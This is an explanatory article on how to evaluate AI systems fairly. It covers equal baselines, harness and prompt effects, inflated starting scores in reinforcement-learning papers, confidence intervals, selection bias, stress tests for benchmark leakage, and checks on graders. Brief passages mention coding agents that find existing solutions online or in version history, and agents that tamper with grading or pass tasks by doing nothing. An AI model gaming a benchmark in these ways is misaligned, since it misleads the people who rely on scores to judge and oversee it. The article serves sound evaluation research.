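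The researchers also tested how much a prompt can contribute. One of the nine problems is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for it includes the best known total, suggestions about where to put large and small circles, and the name of a useful software package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with a plain prompt. Six runs are very few, and if the prompts made no difference, both failures would still fall on the plain prompt one time in five. But researchers who gave such hints only to their own system could easily mistake the effect of the hints for that of a better search method.

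Giving every method the same hints doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. Both baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt than with the plain one. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct its particular mistakes, which would distract a method that doesn't make them. A plain shared prompt is a better starting point. If the developers consider expert advice part of their system, the baseline's builder should get the same amount of time to write some.

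How a problem is set up can matter more than the prompt or the search. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best earlier result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly twenty times as large. If the claimed system alone had used the new version, its developers would have credited the search with a gain that came from a person's mathematical insight.

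In another experiment, the methods designed agent scaffolds, which specify a series of calls to a language model. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and an older system called ADAS each proposed dozens of scaffolds, picked the one that scored highest on the 2024 AIME, and tested it on the 2025 AIME. All three scored lower than a hand-written majority vote over five or ten answers.

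The selected scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than ten points between the two exams, while the majority vote's fell by about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain part of both drops. The rest probably came from choosing the scaffold that had been luckiest on 30 questions, each tried three times. When the researchers retested the most promising fifth of the randomly sampled scaffolds before choosing, they found one that performed about as well as a majority vote of ten, which still gave no reason to prefer a search.

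The baselines also did well in two areas with other kinds of budget. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten competitions with a limit of 24 hours each. Random sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, and both baselines needed an extra step to debug their programs. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems with a limit of 50 programs each.

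### The starting score in reinforcement learning

When developers train an existing model further, the obvious baseline is the model before that training. Several widely discussed papers in 2025 appear to have measured this baseline's score incorrectly, even though it should be easy to measure with the same model and harness.

The papers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In the standard version for mathematics, a program rewards correct answers. Some of the new papers claimed large gains with much weaker guidance, such as a single training example, the model's own confidence, or even random rewards. Gains from random rewards would be remarkable if real, because such rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

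Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in a 2025 blog post. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developers' published score or the score from a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low. In quite a few, the model scored lower after the new training than the untrained model did in a proper test.

The clearest example is *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper reported that training with random rewards added 21.4 points, raising the model's score from about 49% to about 70%. But the untrained model scored 64.3% in the standardized evaluation, and measured from that score, the gain is only about six points.

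*Spurious Rewards*, a commentary by the AI chip designer Graphcore, applied roughly the same correction to the paper's other results. The gain from rewarding wrong answers fell from 24.6 points to about 10, and the gain from rewarding correct ones fell from 28.8 to about 15. The gain from rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the expected format fell from 16.4 points to almost nothing. Much of the training may therefore have taught the model to present answers in a form that the grading program could read.

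A better prompt can produce a similar gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the same project, reports a prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak and colleagues recommend trying simple fixes before crediting training: the correct format for answers, a better parser, the recommended randomness setting, the same length limit, and a few worked examples in the prompt.

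Their argument has a gap, however. They corrected the starting scores but did not retest the trained models, and a better test setup might raise those scores too. If it added 15 points to both sides, the original gain would be right after all. That seems unlikely for a model that has already learned the expected format, but the only way to find out is to run both models in the same setup. Some of the published starting scores also came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models may have had none. Chandak and colleagues reply that better reasoning ought to beat a few free examples, which is reasonable as a standard for a useful gain but doesn't make the comparison matched. Their findings show that the seven papers hadn't established their gains, and stop short of showing that the gains were zero. (Leakage of MATH-500 problems into Qwen's original training is another possible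 explanation for some of them.)

Tu and colleagues did retest trained models. They ran seven that other groups had released, with the same answer checker and number of attempts for all of them. On the 2024 AIME, the results were:

| Trained model | Developers' score | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% |
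| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Six of the seven scores reported by developers are higher than the standardized ones, by up to 16 points. But in seven comparisons on other mathematics tests, five of the developers' scores are lower. Some of the differences arise because attempts were averaged in different ways, and on a 30-question exam one question is worth more than three points. Copied scores can be too high or too low, so a tester can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount for exaggeration.

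The number of attempts is a particularly easy condition to overlook. Some papers count a problem as solved if any of several answers from the trained model is correct, but give the untrained model fewer tries. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, giving it five attempts instead of one raises its chance of solving the problem to 67% without any improvement in the model.

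### One model with two harnesses

Differences in harness can change scores as much as differences between generations of models. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The harness had a larger effect than any other choice in setting up that benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a simpler test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, different prompts and randomness settings gave one model average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that could have been due to chance.

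Even the computer an agent runs on can affect its score. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. Success rates rose as the limits loosened. Under the strictest limit, a brief spike in memory use could end a task that the agent would otherwise have completed.

A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on the same set of unpublished games. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider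 Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but at different levels of reasoning effort, so comparing them doesn't exactly isolate the harness's effect. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points at the maximum level and 45 at the high level, and it cost less both times. Even with reasoning off, Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

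Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own earlier coverage by pointing out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the apparent gain of 92 points falls to 55, which is still very large. The other 37 points appeared only when the harness changed as well.

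To separate the two effects properly, a tester would run both models in both harnesses. OpenAI had tried something similar with Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserved reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. But OpenAI used the benchmark's public games, so the 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% on the unpublished ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those scores aren't directly comparable either, because Opus 5 was also tested on the unpublished games.

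ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare models. Every model gets the same information and has to select for itself what to keep, so no company benefits from software that its rivals lack. ARC Prize also believes a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI argues that this harness tests its models in a way nobody uses them. An earlier version deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to rely on preserved reasoning, and its products preserve it. A test that deletes this reasoning would mislead a customer who wants to know what Astra can do.

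Both arguments are sound, but they support different claims. Two models need a shared harness to show which is better, but a test of what a product can do should use the product's own harness and give the rival one of similar quality. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in Strands' own harness. Strands has an obvious interest in the result, and its harness may have different tools from Astra's. If the figure is right, though, Astra's score of 99.9% in a rich harness is no evidence that Astra is the better model.

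If custom harnesses are allowed, developers may build them around the test. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects software that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder, he accepts general settings available to every customer, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. This is a workable rule. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and anyone who quotes one should include its label.

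### When a method needs a larger budget

Developers may object that equal budgets handicap a method that only works well at scale. For instance, a system might spend its first hour analyzing a problem and building tools, and look useless if the tester stops it there. The objection is fair when the tester has chosen a single small budget. Testers can address it by running both sides at several budgets and comparing the performance curves.

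Suppose a baseline scores 60% with a budget of $1 per problem, 66% with $10 and 68% with $100, while the new system scores 45%, 64% and 75% with the same budgets. The system has a real gain of seven points at $100, but the baseline is the better choice for anyone who can spend only $10 per problem. If the system were still behind at $100, its developers could predict that it would overtake the baseline at $1,000, but they would have to run both at that budget before claiming a gain.

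Gideoni and colleagues drew such curves for their mathematical problems. For each budget up to $20, they estimated the probability that a baseline would match or beat what ShinkaEvolve had found after spending the same amount. Both baselines compared well throughout, and ShinkaEvolve was weakest early on, while it was warming up. They expect this to hold at much larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple method rivaled AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment, though on a different task, finding mathematical proofs. On the spheres problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres with an unknown but probably much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so $20 was clearly too little to show what a search can achieve there.

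Simple methods can also benefit from scale. A study by He and colleagues trained a small model with a deliberately plain form of reinforcement learning that had one stage and fixed settings. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28% to 58% over about 4,000 training steps. Averaged over nine mathematics tests, the finished model scored 54.9%, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and went through nine stages of training. The researchers roughly estimate that their method used half as much computation as ProRL-V2. They also list BroRL, which used almost five times as much computation as their method and scored higher on the 2024 AIME but lower on the 2025 one. BroRL's developers hadn't released the model, so the researchers copied its scores instead of testing it themselves.

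For reinforcement learning, Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for the model before and after training. If the untrained model catches up when given more attempts, the training has mostly made good answers easier to find. This can still save a lot of money, but it is different from enabling the model to solve new problems. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which untrained models did catch up, and others in which long training produced solutions that the untrained model didn't reach by repeated sampling alone.

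The curves may also look different depending on how the tester measures the budget. In the mathematical experiments, the baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because most of the baselines' programs could run at the same time. Someone who pays by the hour would therefore see a bigger advantage for the baselines than someone who pays by the token. Training is paid for once but saves money with each use, so if it costs $10,000 and saves two cents per question, it pays for itself after 500,000 questions. Counting only the cost per question will favor the trained model, and charging the whole training bill to a small test will favor the baseline, so the tester should report the two costs separately.

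## Deciding whether the measured gap is more than chance

Even when testers treat both sides equally, some test items happen to suit one side better, and a language model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Either can produce a small gap without any difference in skill. Testers can estimate how large such chance gaps tend to be, and comparing the two sides item by item makes the estimate more precise.

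### Comparing the two sides item by item

On a test with n items, let b be the number that only the claimed system solves and c the number that only the baseline solves. Items that both solve or both miss don't affect the gap:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the gap. Each item scores +1 if only the system solves it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of items. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, and about 95 in 100 such intervals contain the true gap.

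Suppose the system solves 350 of 500 items and the baseline solves 335, with 40 items solved only by the system (b) and 25 only by the baseline (c). The gap is 3.0 points, with an interval of about −0.15 to 6.15. The interval includes zero, so chance could explain the gap. With the same rates on 2,000 items, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.6, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

A tester who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples, and the interval for the 500 items would be −2.8 to 8.8, almost twice as wide as the paired one. Pairing narrows the interval because models tend to get the same items wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this extra precision "free". When developers publish only totals, outsiders can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, in which Wang (2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of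 models. On many tests, the standard error of the paired gap is close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's accuracy and n is the number of items. At 70% accuracy on 500 items, that is about two points, so a gap of less than four points is doubtful.

The interval is unreliable when the system and the baseline differ on only a few items. Suppose the system wins five items on a test of 100, loses none and ties the rest. If neither were better, each of those five items would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way one time in sixteen. Chance is therefore still a plausible explanation, even though the interval, 0.7 to 9.3 points, excludes zero. The sign test uses this calculation and is the better choice for small counts.

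The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. To correct a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the average gap from the gap on each item and adds up the results within each passage. The tester then squares each passage's total, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by n to get the standard error.

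A fitted statistical model can make a similar correction when comparing more than two systems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that its version assumes questions are equally similar within every passage, which is only an approximation if some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't.

### Variation between items and between runs

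A score would change if the tester drew different items, and it may also change if the model answered the same items again. The two kinds of variance add up:

total variance = variance between items + average variance between runs on the same item

Wang illustrates the difference with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. A spread calculated only from repeated runs doesn't include this uncertainty, and Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench for basing their confidence intervals on such a spread.

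The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published related guidance, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second. A claim of a gain in skill is about the wider population, so the interval has to include the variation between questions. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

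Repeated runs are still useful because, as Wang found, the variation between runs is usually larger than the variation between items once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points to rule out chance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this to about eight points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between two and four.

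The tester should average the scores for each question first and then calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating ten answers to each of 500 questions as 5,000 separate questions would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

One way to check the calculation is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test, in which any gap between two samples from the same model must be due to chance. If 95% intervals exclude zero much more often than one time in 20, they are too narrow. When both samples use the same items, however, the test checks only the variation between runs.

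### Which reasoning gains survived repeated runs

A single run on a small mathematics test can mislead. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times on each of three tests, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes while answering. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, and scores varied most on the 2024 AIME. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to the AIME's 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation much above nine points. Even five points is more than many claimed gains. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

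They then retested published models on six mathematics benchmarks with the same hardware and software, using the best settings they found for each model. Several of these models started from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and went through further reinforcement learning. Their average scores over ten runs on two years of the AIME were:

| Model | 2024 exam | Gain | 2025 exam | Gain |
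|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | 28.7% | – | 22.3% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 1.0 | 24.7% | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 3.3 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 | 24.0% | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 | 27.0% | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 | 30.3% | 8.0 |

Taking all six benchmarks together, Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had made a robust improvement. They found no significant gain for Open-RS3 or STILL-3 and only modest gains for II-Thought and FastCuRL.

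This is a little too harsh on some of the models. The paper's opening figure compares the gains with the spread of the baseline's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points has a standard error of 2.3, counting only the variation between runs, so luck in the answers is unlikely to explain the gain on those 30 questions. It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to other questions. If the true gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would be about −2.5 to 14.5.

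Other gains held up better. Reinforcement learning significantly improved Qwen2.5-Math models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. For example, it raised Oat-Zero-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%. But most of these methods still scored below the instruction-following version released by Qwen's developers, which reached 82.9%. Training on worked solutions from larger models worked best. OpenThinker, trained this way, raised its starting model's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 exam and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 one.

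### Picking the best of many

Developers usually try many variants of a system and report the one that scores highest. On average, that score overstates the variant's true performance, because the top scorer was often lucky. This probably happened with the agent scaffolds chosen using the 2024 AIME.

Suppose 20 variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points, roughly as R1-Distill-1.5B's did across single runs on the AIME. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about nine points too high, which is more than any gain in the table above. On a larger test with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the best of the 20 would still beat the baseline by about two points.

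The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items and then test it once against the baseline on items not used to choose it. The choice can't inflate the new score, so the usual interval applies. If the developers adjust the system after seeing the result, they need new items for the next test, because the old ones have become part of the selection.

A stricter threshold is a weaker substitute. With 20 variants, the tester can divide the usual 5% error rate by 20, which raises the required gap from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.0. This limits false alarms, but the reported gain is still too large. The tester also has to count every variant honestly, including the abandoned ones.

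The same rule applies to picking the strongest of several baselines by their scores on the test data, as the inflated score of Holte's 1R* showed. Choosing which benchmarks to report is another form of selection. A system with no real advantage on any of 20 independent benchmarks still has about a 40% chance of showing a significant gain on at least one.

The 2025 AIME was a rough test of the reasoning models on new problems, since their developers had reported results on the 2024 exam and may have used it to choose between versions. LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points higher than its starting model on the 2024 exam but 0.9 points lower on the 2025 exam. Variation between runs is too small to explain that change. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting to the older exam, but leaked questions or a new exam too hard for small models could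 produce the same pattern.

They also count FastCuRL as a case of overfitting, but the evidence is weaker. Its lead shrank by 2.9 points between the exams, and that change has a standard error of about 2.9 points because scores vary between runs. DeepScaleR's score fell by 6.7 points, but the baseline's fell by 6.4, so DeepScaleR lost only 0.3 points relative to the baseline.

### Three verdicts instead of a pass mark

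An interval that includes zero does not show that a system is no better than its baseline. To show that, the tester has to decide before the test what margin would matter, meaning the smallest gain that would change a decision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise fixes its bounds in advance. The verdict then depends on where the 95% interval lies:

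- **Shown to be better:** the whole interval is above zero.
- **Shown to be no better by a margin that matters:** the whole interval is below the margin.
- **Not settled:** the interval includes zero and extends to the margin or beyond.

With a margin of two points, the earlier example and a tied result give:

| Items | Only the system solves | Only the baseline solves | Gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
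|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 25 | 3.0 | −0.15 to 6.15 | Not settled |
| 2,000 | 160 | 100 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Shown to be better |
| 500 | 32 | 32 | 0.0 | −3.1 to 3.1 | Not settled |
| 2,000 | 130 | 130 | 0.0 | −1.6 to 1.6 | No better by a margin that matters |

On a very large test, the interval might be 0.3 to 1.1 points, which is above zero but below the margin. The gain is then real but too small to matter, and the tester should report both facts.

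Requiring the interval to exclude zero would reject three of the four results in the table, although only the last is good evidence against a useful gain. It would also give people a reason to run small tests. A critic could "refute" almost any claim with 50 items, and a developer could use the same 50 items to claim that a cheap system is as good as an expensive one. Accepting any positive gap is no better, since a system with no advantage would pass about half the time. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) points out that leaderboards ranking average scores without error bars have this problem.

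The tester can also compare the interval with the gain originally claimed. Open-RS3's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the repeated runs on the 2024 AIME, its gain was 1.0 point, with an interval of −3.1 to 5.1 based on the variation between runs. This interval is hard to reconcile with a gain of 10 points but is consistent with a gain of three or four.

Official guidance partly covers how to decide whether a gain is more than chance. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft that includes practices for analyzing and reporting results. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, works on AI measurement. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends statistically robust baselines and power analysis, which estimates how often a test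 of a given size would detect a real gain, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

Power analysis shows that both firm verdicts can require many test items. If the true rates match the earlier example, a 500-item test will detect the three-point gain slightly less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,130 items. If the two sides are equally good but disagree on 13% of items, the tester needs about 2,550 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point gain.

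Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a three-point gap. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, but its assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. However, it also assumes no variation between runs. With that variation included, and under Miller's assumptions about how difficulty varies, the number is about 3,600 with one sampled answer per question and about 1,000 with ten. The advice is therefore reasonable for testers who can sample ten answers per question.

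Benchmarks for agents are often much smaller because each task is long and expensive. Their builders may feel that hard tasks make up for the small number. Wang accepts this for an important open problem, where one success is convincing because nobody could have guessed the answer. But once systems regularly solve some of a benchmark's tasks, a few more successes can be luck, so the usual statistical calculations apply.

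## Stress-testing both the system and the baseline

A gap between the system and the baseline that is too large to be due to chance may still depend on something particular to the test, such as the phrasing of its questions, the year of its data or a lenient grader. A stress test changes one of these and repeats the comparison. If the gap shrinks, part of the gain depended on whatever changed, but finding out why usually takes another test.

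### What a stress test can change

| What changes | Example | What a fall in score suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase the question or reorder its answer options | The system relied on the original phrasing | The new wording is ambiguous |
| Numbers | Change the quantities in a word problem | The system recalled an answer | The new arithmetic is harder, or the answer key is out of date |
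| Requirements | Add or change a rule that a program must follow | The system repeated a familiar solution | The new rule makes the task harder |
| Available inputs | Remove internet access, a file or an image | The system took its answers from that input | The task can't be done properly without it |
| Time or place of the data | Use next year's patients, or another hospital's | The system learned patterns peculiar to the old data | The outcome is now harder to predict, or staff record it differently |
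| Grader | Add stricter checks or a second judge | The old grader accepted wrong answers | The new grader rejects correct ones |

A stress test works best when it changes one thing at a time. A July 2026 update to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a group of benchmarks for coding agents, removed ways of looking up existing solutions, because recent models had started to find them online and in the code's version history. The update also raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500. Any difference between a model's scores before and after the update would therefore reflect both changes, and the extra steps could hide a drop caused by removing the lookups.

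A new, harder benchmark does not stress-test an old one. The best model on *SWE-Bench ProMax* completes only 41.2% of the tasks, but these require changes to an average of 11.4 files and about 262 lines of code. If the same model scores 80% on a benchmark of small repairs, the difference is weak evidence about whether it had seen those repairs before.

The choice of items to alter can also produce a false result. Suppose a model solves each item 70% of the time, and the tester alters only the items it solved in one particular run. Its score on those items was 100% by construction, and it would drop to about 70% on a second run even if the tester altered nothing. The tester should alter all the items or a random sample, and run the originals again too. The tester should also choose the alterations before anyone sees the results, since a critic who tries 20 of them will probably find one that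 makes the gap look smaller.

### Comparing the gap before and after

Both sides must take the stress test, because the result of interest is the change in the gap. Suppose the claimed system scores 84% on the original test and the baseline scores 60%. On the altered test they score 68% and 56%:

- gap before = 84 − 60 = 24 points
- gap after = 68 − 56 = 12 points

The system has lost half of its lead over the baseline. Someone who tested only the system would know that it fell by 16 points, but not how its lead changed. If the baseline had also fallen by 16 points, the lead would be unchanged, and if the baseline had fallen by 30, the lead would have grown.

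A baseline's performance sometimes drops sharply, as it did when Sun, Zhu and Chen tested one on unfiltered gene data. The system and its baseline can also drop together. DeepScaleR and its starting model both scored lower on the 2025 mathematics exams than on the 2024 exams, and DeepScaleR's lead stayed almost the same.

The change in the gap has its own margin of error. If each altered item has an original, the tester can calculate the change for each pair:

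change = (system − baseline on the original) − (system − baseline on the altered version)

The loss is the average of these values, and its standard error comes from their spread, as for any paired gap. If the two tests use unrelated items, the standard error of the loss is the square root of the sum of the two gaps' squared standard errors.

In the example, suppose both tests have 500 unrelated items, and the system or the baseline, but not both, solves 180 of the original items and 160 of the altered ones. The standard error is then about 2.5 points for each gap and about 3.5 for the loss. The 95% interval for the loss is about 5 to 19 points. The remaining gap of 12 points has an interval of about 7 to 17, so the system is still better than the baseline on the altered test. With only 100 items in each test and the same rates, the interval for the loss would be about −3 to 27, and the tester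 couldn't tell whether the advantage had shrunk. In general, detecting a change in a gap takes about twice as many items as detecting a gap of the same size, unless pairing the items makes the estimate more precise.

### When the altered items are harder

A gap in points can change simply because the test has become harder. Suppose the system scores 98% and the baseline 90%, a gap of eight points. The system can gain at most two more points, so the test is too easy to show the full difference. On a harder version, the system scores 89% and the baseline 60%, and the gap grows to 29 points. The system's odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about 5.4 times the baseline's on both versions.

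A very hard test has the opposite problem. If the system falls from 40% to 20% and the baseline from 6% to 3%, both lose half their successes, but the gap between them also halves, from 34 percentage points to 17. Reporting odds as well as percentage points helps readers avoid misreading such cases. In the main example, the system's odds fall from 3.5 times the baseline's to about 1.7 times, so its lead shrinks on both measures.

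Some altered items may also be impossible to solve, for example because the alteration introduced a contradiction. Whether this could explain the results in the main example depends on how easy the answers are to guess. In a coding test, where a guess almost never works, impossible items would have to make up 19% of the test to lower the system's score from 84% to 68%. That would also lower the baseline's score from 60% to about 49%, but the baseline scored 56%, so something else must have hurt the system in particular.

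In a yes-or-no test, the same scores would be much weaker evidence. If 45% of the altered items were impossible and both the system and the baseline guessed on them, they would score about 69% and 56%, almost exactly as in the example. The supposed loss of a familiar advantage could then be due entirely to careless editing. Before running the system or the baseline, the tester should have somebody solve a sample of the altered items and confirm the answers.

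### MaxxBench and its replication

MaxxBench, published by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo in October 2026, tests agents on altered versions of coding tasks they may already know. It makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

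The original tasks should have been fairly well protected from leakage. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's builders wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects the tasks are based on. The agents work without internet access, and the tests check what a program does rather than whether it matches a particular solution.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, replicated the comparison in November with two Chinese models and one harness:

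| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each model had four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. Variation between attempts could give each model's drop in score a standard error of up to about four points, so this variation is unlikely to explain either drop. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither model is a simple baseline. Running an agent with few parts on both versions of the tasks would have shown whether the more elaborate systems lost an advantage or the tasks became harder for everyone.

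Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may be overfitted to the familiar tasks, which is plausible. But the replication doesn't control for difficulty, and a fairly small increase in difficulty would be enough to explain the drop in scores. If every altered task had one extra requirement that DeepSeek missed 18% of the time, its score would fall from 75.8% to about 62%. A miss rate of 19% would explain Kimi's drop.

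Difficulty and familiarity can also interact. An agent that knows the original task may overlook a new rule because it expects the old one. But much of a remembered solution may still work after a small change, and then the drop in performance understates how much familiarity helped on the original task.

A good control is to make the same kinds of alteration to tasks that no model could have seen. Suppose the alterations lower a system's score from 84% to 68% on familiar tasks, and from 74% to 66% on newly written ones. The score drops eight points even on unfamiliar tasks, so only the other eight points of the 16-point drop are evidence of familiarity. This assumes that the alterations make both sets of tasks harder by a similar amount, which the tester can check by having programmers attempt some of each.

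Benchmark builders who plan ahead could write two versions of every task, toss a coin to decide which one to publish, and keep the other private. Over many tasks, the two sets would be equally hard on average. If a later system consistently did better on the published versions, publication would be the likely reason. The drawback is that the builders would have to write and check twice as many versions.

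For a benchmark that is already public, an older model can serve as the control if its training ended before the benchmark appeared. If that model's score drops by the same amount, the altered tasks are probably just harder, although a weak model may score too low on the originals to drop very far. Testers can also make some tasks easier, for instance by removing a requirement. If the grader is correct, a system that does worse on an easier version of a familiar task is probably relying on the original.

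RosettaBench's *LLM Benchmark 2026* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes. It gives models 150 problems from programming contests and asks for solutions in invented programming languages. One small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 70% in Python and 0.7% on the main set in the invented languages. Most models mixed Python into their answers, which RosettaBench treats as a sign of memorization. But a person who knows Python well would also make such mistakes in an unfamiliar language, even without having memorized the answers. To test for memorized problems, the benchmark would need new contest problems in both Python and the invented languages.

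Even a well-controlled drop in score doesn't prove that the test leaked into training, because developers may have trained the model on many similar tasks without including the test itself. Telling these cases apart requires direct evidence, such as the model reproducing hidden test content.

### Testing the grader itself

Evaluators can test a grader on agents whose correct score they know in advance. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and so should one that tampers with the grading but solves no task. If either scores well, the system being evaluated may also have gained some of its score without solving tasks.

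*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the booking database is unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored lower, at 35%.

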